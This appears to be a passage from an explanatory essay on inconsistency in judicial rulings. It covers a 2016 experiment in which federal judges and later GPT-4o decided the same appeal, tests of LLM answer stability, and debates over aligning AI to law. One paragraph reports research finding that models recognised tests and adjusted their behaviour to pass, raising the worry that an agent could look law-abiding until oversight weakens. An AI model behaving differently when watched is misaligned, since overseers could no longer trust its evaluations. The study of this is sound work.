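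Mehmood and colleagues also report that higher courts heard fewer appeals from these judges' rulings and reversed fewer of them, and that reoffending did not rise. They see this as a sign that the added leniency did not make decisions worse. The reoffending result supports that view, but the appeal results are harder to interpret because acquitted defendants have no reason to appeal. A rise in acquittals could therefore reduce appeals even if the quality of the rulings stayed the same.

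The result could be due to chance if researchers also tested other religious periods or outcomes, but the 10% rise per hour and the contrast with non-Muslim judges make that less likely. No independent team is known to have reproduced the finding.

### Compared with the gaps between judges

Even if the reported sizes are accurate, most of these effects are small compared with the differences between judges. Spamann calculated that an asylum judge three quarters of the way up the ranking by grant rate granted asylum more than 20 percentage points more often than one a quarter of the way up, even after adjusting for the applicant's nationality, the court and other recorded factors.

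| Factor and type of case | Largest reported effect | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|
| A day 10°F warmer, asylum | 1.1 points | More than 20 points, lower to upper quartile |
| Granting the previous claim, asylum | 3.3 points | More than 20 points, lower to upper quartile |
| The Monday after the clock change, federal sentences | 5% | 11% on average between two judges in the same office, 1988 to 1993 |

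The temperature effect is 1.1 points for every 10°F, so the temperature would have to rise by more than 180°F to match the difference between those two asylum judges. The clock-change effect is nearly half as large as the average difference between two federal judges, but it did not appear in later data.

The football effect, at 6%, is also smaller than the 11% difference between federal judges, but juvenile courts in Louisiana may differ from federal courts. Eren and Mocan's figures for single offences don't show how much the Louisiana judges differ from each other. Sentences for simple battery averaged 350 days with a standard deviation of 194, but that spread reflects differences between offenders as well as between judges.

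Ramadan could be an exception. A 40% increase would raise a 20% acquittal rate, for example, to 28%. Eight points would be a large effect for a single month, but it can't be compared with the gap between judges in the same Pakistani or Indian court without figures on that gap.

A small effect can still change many rulings when it applies to every judge. If a 10°F rise in temperature lowered the grant rate by 1.1 percentage points, 100,000 decisions on days that much warmer would include about 1,100 fewer grants. But effects of that size are hard to establish. With a grant rate of around 35%, a researcher would need about 36,000 rulings on warm days and as many on cool days to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Matching a few courts to the wrong weather station can also shift the estimate by as much as the effect itself.

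## One appeal decided by federal judges and by language models

Court records rarely show how a second judge would have decided the same case, or how the first judge would have decided it with a more likeable defendant, but an experiment can show both. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 32 United States federal judges decide the same appeal, but varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The Second Circuit study of 1974 had also given many judges the same files, but without varying them. Two other researchers later gave the appeal to a language model, which responded very differently from the judges.

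### The case and its variations

The judges had to imagine sitting on the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and decide a simplified version of a real case. Momčilo Perišić, Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian war, had organised arms and personnel for the Bosnian Serb army, knowing that it was committing war crimes. The tribunal's statute punishes aiding and abetting such crimes but does not define the term. The judges had to decide whether a conviction required help "specifically directed" at the crimes or any substantial help was enough.

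A computer randomly gave each judge one of two earlier decisions by the Appeals Chamber. One rejected the requirement of specific direction over more than twenty pages, which supported the conviction. The other included specific direction in a brief definition, which supported the appeal. According to *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), neither decision was technically binding, because both concerned different facts and arguably did not depend on this point. Lawyers and judges still rely on such decisions all the time.

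The computer also randomly assigned one of two defendants, who had given the same kind of help to the same kind of army.

| | Unsympathetic defendant | Sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Serb | Croat |
| During the war | No mention of NATO | Had contacts with NATO |
| After retiring | Chaired a nationalist party | Helped lead a reconciliation commission |
| Attitude | Mocked the tribunal and showed no regret | Expressed deep regret at all the bloodshed |

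None of these differences is relevant to whether the defendant committed the crime, although a judge may consider remorse when choosing a sentence. The judges had up to 55 minutes to decide the appeal and write brief reasons.

### How the federal judges decided

The American judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the sympathetic defendant's, by 45 percentage points. The precedent had no detectable effect. If anything, the judges affirmed more often when they had the precedent that favoured the defendant. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character.

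The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never the defendant's character, the factor that best predicted the result. The judges may not have realised that it influenced them, or they may have chosen not to mention it.

With about 16 judges per defendant, a 45-point gap is a difference of roughly seven judges. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but the margin of error is around 30 points either way. The sample was also too small to rule out an effect of precedent. With 16 judges per precedent, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 45 points or more.

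Only 7% of the American judges had prior knowledge of international criminal law. The trial judgment, precedent and statute ran to more than 50,000 words, so the judges had to rely heavily on the lawyers' short briefs. In one version, the prosecution's brief mistakenly had "required" instead of "rejected" in its description of the precedent, though nothing in the judges' reasons suggests that this confused them. Some of the iPads also froze. Spamann and colleagues later excluded two judges who might have seen more than one version of the case and one who declined to decide, leaving 29.

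They combined these 29 judges with 270 from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. Outside the United States, they added a third precedent, the tribunal's real 2013 decision to overturn Perišić's conviction, and disguised the names. Its facts were identical to those of the appeal, so any judge who followed it had to overturn the conviction. Yet judges who received it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than those whose precedent supported upholding it, a difference that could be due to chance.

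The gap between the two defendants was nine points across all 299 judges, just short of statistical significance. If the gap among the American judges was still about 45 points, it was only about five among the other 270. The gap may have been smaller partly because 81% of all the judges upheld the conviction, but that rate still allowed a gap of up to 38 points, so the American result is a poor guide to judges in general.

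The result from this one appeal may not be a good guide to American judges in other cases. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy influenced them and at best weak evidence that the law did. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the few experiments that directly test the effect of law and called that effect "puzzlingly weak". The weak effect of law has appeared more consistently than the strong effect of sympathy. Judges may still follow precedent more closely in their own courts, where they know the law and a higher court can reverse them.

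### The same appeal decided by GPT-4o

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the American experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not.

Law students had responded in the same way. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn 2024), 91 students from elite American law schools decided the appeal. Their decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. The students also went through the documents in a different order from the judges and wrote different kinds of reasons.

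In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it explicitly to consider sympathy. Its responses sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but described them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules and ignores everything else.

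Posner's explanation is that language models learn law from its "official story", the reasons judges publish. This fits the American experiment, in which the judges' reasons left out the defendant's character. Such reasons would give a model far more examples of judges citing precedent than of judges admitting to sympathy. The explanation is untested, though, and a developer's later training could also make a model less likely to favour one defendant over another.

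GPT-4o's training data may also have included information about the real Perišić case. That alone would not explain the model's response to precedent, because information about the real outcome should push its decisions in the same direction whichever precedent it received.

Posner and Saran's claim that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did is too strong, because neither precedent was binding. A judge who gave little weight to a definition mentioned in passing did not necessarily misapply the law. The experiment shows more clearly that GPT-4o relied heavily on the precedent it received.

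In a lecture in April 2026, Posner said the pattern had held in further experiments. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in one of them, the task was to choose which jurisdiction's law to apply, apparently in the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had used. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Those judges had shown no sign that sympathy influenced them, so the models' advantage in that case was accuracy rather than resistance to emotion.

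### Repeated runs are not separate judges

Giving the same case to a model hundreds of times is closer to asking one judge hundreds of times, with the judge's memory erased after each ruling, than to asking hundreds of judges. Differences between the model's runs resemble occasion noise. When many judges each rule once, their rulings vary because of both occasion noise and lasting differences between the judges.

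If a model upholds a conviction in 90% of its runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If a court has ten judges, nine who would always uphold the conviction and one who never would, two different judges picked at random will disagree 20% of the time. Unlike rerunning the model, asking the same judge again would never change the result.

More runs give a more precise estimate of how that model behaves with that prompt, but they do not show how another company's model, or the next version of the same one, would rule. To measure an equivalent of the disparity between judges, researchers would have to compare different models on the same cases. Even then, the models might agree partly because they were trained on much of the same text.

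Using one model for every case could remove the differences between judges, but it would also spread the model's mistakes. If twenty judges decide 50 cases each and one of them misreads a rule, the error affects up to 50 people. The same error by a model deciding all 1,000 cases would affect up to 1,000. An appeal court might correct such a widespread error sooner, but only if someone recognised it.

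### Tests of whether models give stable answers

According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way. The American Arbitration Association has developed a platform for resolving disputes with AI. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy included installing an in-ground trampoline, though the answer did not decide the case.

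Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether a model gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. They prepared 500 questions from real cases, each with the facts, both sides' arguments and the question of who should win. They set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero to make its answers as repeatable as possible. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 still sometimes favored different sides when asked the same question again.

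Another problem is that small changes in wording can change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this with yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language. All the models tested, including GPT-4, gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the same question. Their answers correlated at most moderately with people's, and the correlation was strongest for larger models trained to follow instructions.

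Some models gave the same answer to almost every question. Such a model would look stable if researchers only repeated their questions, but changing the wording would reveal contradictions. A model that always answers yes, for example, would agree both that an ambulance is a vehicle under a park's ban on vehicles and that the ambulance falls outside the ban.

These findings are compatible with Posner's report that models applied the choice-of-law rules with complete consistency. A model can be steady when a rule clearly settles the case but still change its answers when both sides have good arguments. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent in the war crimes appeal, yet was unstable on some of the 500 questions. Companies have since replaced the models used in the two tests, and newer ones may be more stable. Posner's result is encouraging, but one legal problem cannot show how often newer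 models would change their answers across hundreds of difficult ones.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet ready for use in judges' chambers. The models' instability is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that judges are steadier, because researchers have not asked judges the same 500 questions twice. A judge would remember the first answer, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

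### Agreement on an uncertain reading

Even a perfectly stable model can be wrong. One panel of the tribunal that heard Perišić's case required specific direction and overturned his conviction, while another panel of the same tribunal rejected that requirement at length. A model that always followed the precedent it received would give opposite answers depending on which decision its user supplied. Its method would be consistent, but if the question had a single right answer, at least one of its readings of the law would be wrong.

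Different models can also agree on a question that the rules leave open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the grading rules settled both parts of the assessment, all 29 graders agreed by the study's measure. Where the rules left a question of interpretation open, the examiners split two to one, but 22 of the 26 models gave grades in or near the range that the two examiners in the majority chose.

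One disagreement was over answers that left out the decisive legal citation. The rules divided grades into tiers but did not settle whether this omission should determine the tier or only affect the grade within it. Both readings made sense. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the minority reading, and it did not follow that reading consistently.

The human majority was only two of three examiners, so the study cannot show which reading most examiners would prefer. But it shows that counting how many models favor a reading can make a question look more settled than it is. If a court chose the model that agreed most often with the majority of a human panel, it would also adopt the majority's reading of the open questions, and the minority's reading could disappear without anyone having shown it was wrong.

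*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related objection to Newsom's use of ChatGPT. Asking a model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can find it. Making models more reliable would address only the second assumption. When ordinary readers disagree about what a word means, a stable one-word answer hides that disagreement, which the judge needs to know about.

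### Whether a judge should ignore sympathy

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) note in *Heart Versus Head* that judges' oaths require them to set aside their feelings about the people before them. Politicians and the public expect the same. By that standard, GPT-4o did what judges promise to do. Courts have traditionally been more tolerant of emotional appeals to juries, and one court wrote in 1897 that tears had always been "legitimate arguments before a jury".

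Posner doubts that this makes the model a good judge. Experienced judges are generally better at the job than law students, and the model behaved like the students. Judges may have learned when strict adherence to precedent would cause injustice. Posner and Saran therefore suggest that departures from formalism may be an essential part of judging rather than a flaw. Claude, another language model, drafted this summary of their paper, but Posner and Saran themselves added that they doubt there are many cases where strict application of rules is desirable and emotion might cloud a judge's thinking.

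The comparison with students is weaker than it seems, because judges can be better than students overall and still have some worse habits. The 61 federal judges in the car accident case also showed no sign that sympathy influenced them, so it is unclear whether experience makes judges respond to sympathy.

The war crimes appeal is also a poor example of wise mercy. The defendants differed in nationality and politics as well as remorse, so the experiment cannot distinguish compassion for a repentant man from prejudice against a Serb. Both had given the same kind of help, so if convicting one of them for it was unjust, convicting the other was too.

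Defenders of judicial discretion have a better argument when following a rule would produce a result its drafters did not foresee or would not have wanted. A judge might then consider the purpose of the rule or the consequences of the ruling. Those reasons differ from liking the defendant, and the judge can state them openly for an appeal court to assess. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o could recognise such a case.

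Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. He said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But the federal judges' reasons had the same defect, since they left out the defendant's character. People can still question a judge and hold the judge responsible for the ruling.

Sympathy has a more legitimate role in sentencing. After deciding the appeal, the judges in the seven-country study also chose a prison term, which averaged about five and a half years shorter for the sympathetic defendant. Part of that difference may be proper, because remorse can count at that stage, and a good sentencing judge, human or artificial, would have to give it weight. But the judges also gave terms about three years longer when the instructions used 40 years rather than 10 as an example, which a good judge would ignore because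 the number had no legal bearing on the case.

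## Is law as applied too noisy to give AI its values?

In the war crimes appeal, a language model decided a legal dispute. Several legal scholars also want law to shape how AI systems behave outside court, such as when they book a hotel or work for a government department. At present, developers shape this behaviour mostly with their own rules and with feedback on a model's answers. Law is an attractive alternative because legislatures and courts make it in public. But if two judges in the same building can treat the same claim in opposite ways, an AI system that learned from their rulings might learn the law along with a good deal that depended only on which judge heard the case.

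### Obeying the law and learning from it

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that AI agents serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law, even when their users tell them to. By agents they mean systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. They worry most about agents in government, because human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by agents that never refuse would be more prone to tyranny. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with high-stakes uses and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

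In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that AI should learn from law as well as obey it. Nobody can specify in advance the right action for every situation an AI system will meet. People who write contracts and statutes have the same problem, and deal with it partly by using broad standards that others can apply to new situations. Nay would teach AI systems these methods. He would also use public law as a "knowledge base of democratically endorsed values", whether or not anyone enforces it against the AI.

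Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, is closer to Nay than to O'Keefe and colleagues. He thinks law should be a coach for AI and not only an umpire. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, during the Indianapolis 500, when rooms cost $1,000. Contract law has well-developed ways of working out what the user probably meant. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would stop the assistant from choosing a worse room to earn the developer a higher commission. Criminal law would rule out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

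An agent that only has to obey the law needs to know whether an action is forbidden, but one that takes its values from law also needs to know how much things matter, like how serious fraud is compared with robbery. The judges Clancy and colleagues interviewed disagreed about such comparisons.

### The case for law

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate source of constraints than a developer's own values. One of their examples is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and many critics concluded that its employees' politics had shaped the product. O'Keefe and colleagues write that law in a republic is morally imperfect but has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. Legislators chosen by different electorates have to approve a federal statute,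 and independent courts can strike it down. People also agree more about which sources of law are authoritative than about which ethical theory is right. Unlike ethics, law has courts that can settle disputes about what it means.

None of these scholars thinks law alone is enough. Nay admits that it partly reflects who has held power and is not a perfect summary of what citizens want. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which O'Keefe and Boeglin contributed, treats law as a "lower bound" that developers can combine with other approaches. Boeglin responds to the complaint that law is unjust by arguing that the remedy is to reform it for everyone. An AI system has to follow some set of norms, and he doubts that the alternatives are more workable or more legitimate.

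Boeglin also argues that law is easier for a machine to learn than ethics. He considers three ways of training a model:

- It can imitate approved examples, and law supplies many of them in statutes and decided cases.
- It can try out answers and receive grades, which works best when the graders agree. Boeglin thinks lawyers agree more about whether an action is legal than people do about whether it is ethical.
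- It can infer a goal from how people act, provided they act consistently. Boeglin suggests that a model could infer the law from how judges rule.

Each method depends on some consistency in the material. Boeglin quotes the legal AI researcher Henry Prakken, who wrote that a computer can find patterns in past cases if they are "by and large consistently decided". The gaps between asylum judges in Miami are hard to reconcile with that condition.

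An AI could also learn what the law requires without acting on it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour to pass. She worries that an agent could appear law-abiding during tests and break the law once oversight weakens. This would be a problem even if judges always agreed.

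### The noise objection

Boeglin considers the objection that law is too inconsistent to guide AI. He replies that inconsistency usually makes it harder to understand the law's general purposes than to apply the law to specific cases. This is a reasonable answer if the inconsistency is between doctrines, since lawmakers often agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason for it. Asylum judges have the opposite kind of disagreement, because they all apply the same general test but reach different results for similar applicants.

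Hernandez Delgado also objects to treating law as a "stable proxy for societal values". Her reasons are that legal systems conflict with one another, and that laws can lag behind society or reflect the biases of dominant groups. Combining these doubts with the evidence about judges gives a more specific objection:

1. Judges give unlike rulings in like cases.
2. An AI system that learns from law would learn from those rulings.
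3. A source that varies this much cannot supply stable values.

The conclusion follows only if all three statements are true, and each needs qualification.

### What judges disagree about

In asylum and sentencing, similar cases clearly get different rulings. But judges in both fields have unusually wide discretion. Asylum judges decide which applicants to believe, and sentencing judges decide how many months to impose.

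The 50 judges in the Second Circuit experiment differed over how long to imprison people, not over whether those people had committed crimes. When one judge chose three years and another 20 for the same man, both accepted that what he had done was illegal. An AI agent deciding whether to help someone do the same thing would need to know only that it was illegal. Boeglin draws on a distinction between conduct rules, which govern how the public behaves, and decision rules, which govern how officials respond. Most of the variation measured in asylum and sentencing concerns officials' decisions, so it is weak evidence that judges disagree about what ordinary people, or AI agents acting for them, may do.

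Court records also overstate how often judges disagree, because many clear disputes never reach a judge. Suppose 1,000 customers have disputes with their builders. In 900 of these disputes, the contract clearly settles the matter, so the parties reach a deal. The other 100 go to court, where two judges would disagree about 40. A researcher who looked only at court cases would find disagreement in 40% of them, although the judges would disagree about only 4% of all the disputes.

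The selection of hard cases explains disagreement between judges less well in sentencing and asylum, the fields with the best evidence. Federal judges sentence both defendants who quickly plead guilty and those who fight the charge. Asylum officers grant some strong claims before they reach court, but people the government has already caught go straight to a judge. Discretion therefore accounts for more of the disagreement in these fields than the selection of hard cases does.

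As evidence that lawyers agree about legality, Boeglin cites a report that appeal courts affirm more than 90% of federal trial courts' decisions. Losing parties probably appeal the more doubtful rulings, so the rate might be even higher if every ruling were appealed. But an appeal court can affirm a ruling it disagrees with. Since *Gall*, appeal courts have had to defer to trial judges on sentences, so they could uphold both 36 months and 66 months for the same crime. A high rate of affirmance therefore shows that most rulings fall within what the law permits, but not how much they differ.

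Some rules of conduct leave room for disagreement too. Kolt and colleagues want an AI system to avoid fraudulent claims when it markets a product and to meet the legal standard of care when it helps with a medical diagnosis. Whether a claim is misleading or a precaution is adequate can depend on who decides. The asylum and sentencing studies cannot show how often judges would differ on such questions, but it would be surprising if they always agreed.

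### Which legal materials a model learns from

Language models learn from more than trial outcomes. According to Kolt and colleagues, a model's initial training text includes legislation, case law, patents and legal treatises. The agents O'Keefe and colleagues describe would look up statutes and precedents, and could consult a lawyer in hard cases. Boeglin's idea of inferring the law from judges' behaviour comes closest to training on outcomes, but he offers it alongside methods that use written rules and reasons.

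How much noise a model takes in depends partly on its training material. A database entry that records only "denied" reflects the judge as well as the claim. An appellate opinion explains its result and binds lower courts, so a model trained mainly on opinions may learn something more uniform than the practice of individual courtrooms. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were unaffected by the defendant's character, while the judges' decisions showed the reverse pattern.

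Much of the case for law is that people have tested it in practice. Boeglin praises its refinement over centuries of real disputes, and Kolt and colleagues value its concreteness. A developer who relies on the more uniform material and leaves out trial rulings because they are noisy loses much of the record of how the rules work. For example, the statute and the leading opinions don't settle whether two beatings by the police amount to persecution, and the immigration judges who decide such questions every day reach different answers.

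Reading the text alone would not remove human choices either. Kolt and colleagues say a developer has to decide how a model interprets law, for example by keeping closely to its wording or by following its purpose. Hernandez Delgado sees problems with both. An agent that follows the wording may satisfy it while defeating the point of the law. An agent that follows the purpose has to judge what the purpose is, and she argues that this brings back the disputes over values that law was supposed to avoid. A company that chooses the method for its model also regains some of the influence that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to take from it.

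### Predicting what a court would do

Differences between judges can affect even an AI agent that only obeys the law. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how such an agent should decide when the law is unclear. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, but its prediction may then depend on which judge it imagines.

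O'Keefe and colleagues compare the problem with one federal courts already face. When a federal court applies state law to a question the state's courts have not settled, it predicts what the state's highest court would decide. An agent that did the same would not have to guess which trial judge might hear the case, but its answers could still change when the members of the highest court changed. It would also need limits on what its predictions could consider. O'Keefe and colleagues would not want an agent to treat an act as lawful because it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence. And some rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, so there would be no ruling to predict.

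An agent that obeys the law can respond to disagreement among judges with caution. Suppose 30 of 100 judges would find a business plan illegal, and the agent refuses any plan that more than ten would find illegal. It would refuse this plan, and it would still refuse if the number rose to 60 or fell to 15, so moderate changes among the judges would not affect its decision. O'Keefe suggested something similar in an earlier essay, which Boeglin quotes. O'Keefe's agent would not take a clearly illegal action. If an action was only possibly illegal, the agent would ask a legal adviser, human or artificial, and weigh the likely legal consequences against the benefit to its user.

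An overly cautious agent would be useless, since the United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions. Boeglin would have it focus on serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce.

Caution helps much less when a system has to learn what is fair. Refusing asylum can send someone back to persecution, and granting it to someone who does not qualify is also a mistake, so neither answer is the safe one. A judge who is unsure whether to impose three years or 20 still has to pass a sentence. Noise in rulings is therefore a much stronger objection to learning society's values from them than to an agent that refuses to break the law.

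### What averaging removes

Averaging the rulings of many judges can yield a stable answer even when they differ, because their errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* rulings has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Averaging four rulings therefore halves the noise, and averaging 100 reduces it to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the judges share.

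Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 60 months. Judges give 72 months on average, so their shared bias is 12 months. Individual sentences have a standard deviation of 20 months around that average, which is the noise. The last column combines noise and bias by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Judges averaged | Noise left in the average | Shared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
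| 1 | 20 months | 12 months | 23.3 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 12 months | 15.6 months |
| 25 | 4 months | 12 months | 12.6 months |
| 100 | 2 months | 12 months | 12.2 months |

In the experiment by Clancy and colleagues with real judges, the features of the case left 55% of the variation in prison terms unexplained. If this unexplained variation were independent from one interview to the next, averaging each offender's sentence over all 208 interviews would reduce it to about a quarter of one percent of the original variation (55/208). The resulting ranking of the sixteen offenders would be very stable, although hardly any single judge might agree with all of it.

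A large number of rulings may reflect only a few independent opinions. Suppose ten judges each decide 100 cases, and their average severity varies with a standard deviation of five months. This leaves an uncertainty of 5/√10, or about 1.6 months, in the overall average. Dividing by √1,000 instead would give 0.16 months, which is ten times too small because each judge's severity affects all 100 of that judge's rulings.

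Averaging also does not correct an unjust rule that every judge follows, such as the old 100-to-1 ratio for crack and powder cocaine. A model trained on prison sentences from those years would learn the ratio more firmly with every additional case. Here critics should worry about the consistent part of the law, which the noise objection does not address.

### Training on a divided bench

Averaging can also produce a grant rate that matches no judge in the court when judges belong to distinct camps. Suppose half the judges grant 20% of similar claims and the other half grant 80%, with equal caseloads. A developer trains a model to produce an estimate, *q*, of the chance that a claim succeeds. The model's penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the judge grants the claim and *q*² when the judge denies it. If judges grant a share *p* of claims, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which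 simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Here *p* is 50%, the average of 20% and 80%, so the trained model estimates a 50% chance of success.

Judges can agree on a lot and still produce the 50%. Suppose the records do show how strong each claim is, and the judges rank the claims in the same order but differ on how strong a claim must be to succeed. The table shows what the model would learn before and after strict judges replace all the lenient ones.

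| Out of 100 claims | Lenient judges | Strict judges | Chance of a grant learned from both | Chance learned after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | Grant | Grant | 100% | 100% |
| Middle 60 | Grant | Deny | 50% | 0% |
| Weakest 20 | Deny | Deny | 0% | 0% |
| **All claims** | **80% granted** | **20% granted** | **50%** | **20%** |

If the judges are right when they agree, the model can learn the right treatment of 40 claims from either set of judges. The replacement affects only the middle 60. This is the most favourable case. If the judges also disagree about which claims are strong, fewer answers are safe, and we can't tell how many from grant rates alone.

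The model still has to decide the middle 60 claims. It could decide them at random according to the learned probability, but then it would treat similar claims differently, which is the fault it was supposed to avoid. It could instead follow the more common ruling. If 49% of the judges were strict, it would grant all 60 claims, and if 51% were strict, it would deny them all. Replacing two lenient judges in a hundred with strict ones would therefore lower the model's overall grant rate from 80% to 20%, while lowering the court's own rate by only about one point. The developer could also tell the model which judge made each ruling. The model could then reproduce both camps' rulings accurately, but someone would have to choose which camp it should follow.

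In the table, the learned grant rate falls from 50% to 20% without any change in the statute. How quickly it fell would depend on which rulings the developer chose to train on. If the developer kept all the old rulings and added an equal number from the new bench, the model would learn a rate of 35%. It would reach 20% only if the developer dropped the old rulings.

Real immigration courts have undergone a similar change since 2024, though the rules and the claims changed along with the judges. Kolt and colleagues consider law's adaptability an advantage because a model's target updates "automatically" as legislatures amend statutes and courts reinterpret them. But replacing judges changes outcomes without any vote on the law. O'Keefe and colleagues base much of law's legitimacy on the broad approval that a statute needs, and the Attorney General can appoint immigration judges without that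 approval.

The appointments have some democratic backing, because voters chose the president who chose the Attorney General, but that backing comes through only one administration. O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following agents partly as protection against abuses of government power. An agent whose idea of the law shifted whenever an administration replaced its judges would offer less of that protection.

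### The comparison with human ratings

These problems would count against law only if another source of values did better. The main alternative is human feedback, in which people compare two answers from a model and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Nay objects that surveys, and asking people to label situations as ethical or unethical, provide no authoritative way to combine what different people want. Kolt and colleagues add that much current training serves company policies or individual users' preferences, and that many of the systems that score a model's answers are not public.

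The same math that applies to a divided court applies to raters. If half of them prefer the blunter of two answers 80% of the time and the other half prefer it 20% of the time, the model learns that the two answers are equally good. If the company replaces the first half with raters like the second, the model learns to avoid bluntness. Outsiders might never find out about the change, whereas journalists and researchers could follow the dismissal of immigration judges in public records.

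But raters could be more consistent than judges. Fischman estimated that two New York asylum judges would have disagreed on at least 28.8% of Chinese applicants' claims. Two raters from a pool that splits five to one on every comparison would disagree slightly less often, 27.8% of the time (2 × 5/6 × 1/6). If the pool split three to one, they would disagree 37.5% of the time, which is within the range Fischman found for the judges.

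Neither figure would show which source is better. Raters agree easily when one answer is obviously worse, just as judges do when a claim is hopeless, so how often they agree depends on the questions. A fair test would put the same questions to both groups.

Ratings have practical advantages in such a test. A developer can show one pair of answers to 100 people, measure how much they disagree and average the results, while courts usually give each case to one judge. Developers can also recruit raters from many parts of society, while judges are a small group of lawyers. Raters can also judge behaviour that is lawful but unkind, where law often gives little guidance.

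Courts have other advantages. Judges often give reasons, a losing party can usually appeal, and a higher court can settle a disagreement for everyone. Averaging the ratings of 100 people reduces noise but gives the minority no way to argue that the majority was wrong. These are good reasons to prefer law where a court has resolved the question, but they are weaker where judges keep disagreeing and no higher court steps in, as in much of asylum law.

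### Deciding the contested cases

Boeglin suggests that an AI system could pass an ethical decision to a person when the law no longer offers guidance. The same approach would suit the 60 claims in the middle of the table, so a developer would not have to average them. The system would learn from the rulings on which judges agree and report the rest as unsettled. This avoids presenting one group of judges' view as society's, but it requires data on how different judges treat similar cases, and the hardest decisions would still depend on who makes them.

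Where law-following agents do need a single interpretation of a rule, O'Keefe and colleagues worry that letting one trial judge decide it would spread that judge's peculiar views or mistakes to every agent at once. They suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases.

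A panel helps most when a clear majority of judges agree. If 80% of judges favour one reading of a rule, a single random judge adopts the minority reading 20% of the time. A panel of three that decides by majority vote does so 10.4% of the time, provided its members vote independently. If judges are split evenly, a panel has a 50% chance of choosing either reading, just as a single judge does, and every agent in the country would then follow the panel's choice until a higher court or the legislature changed it.
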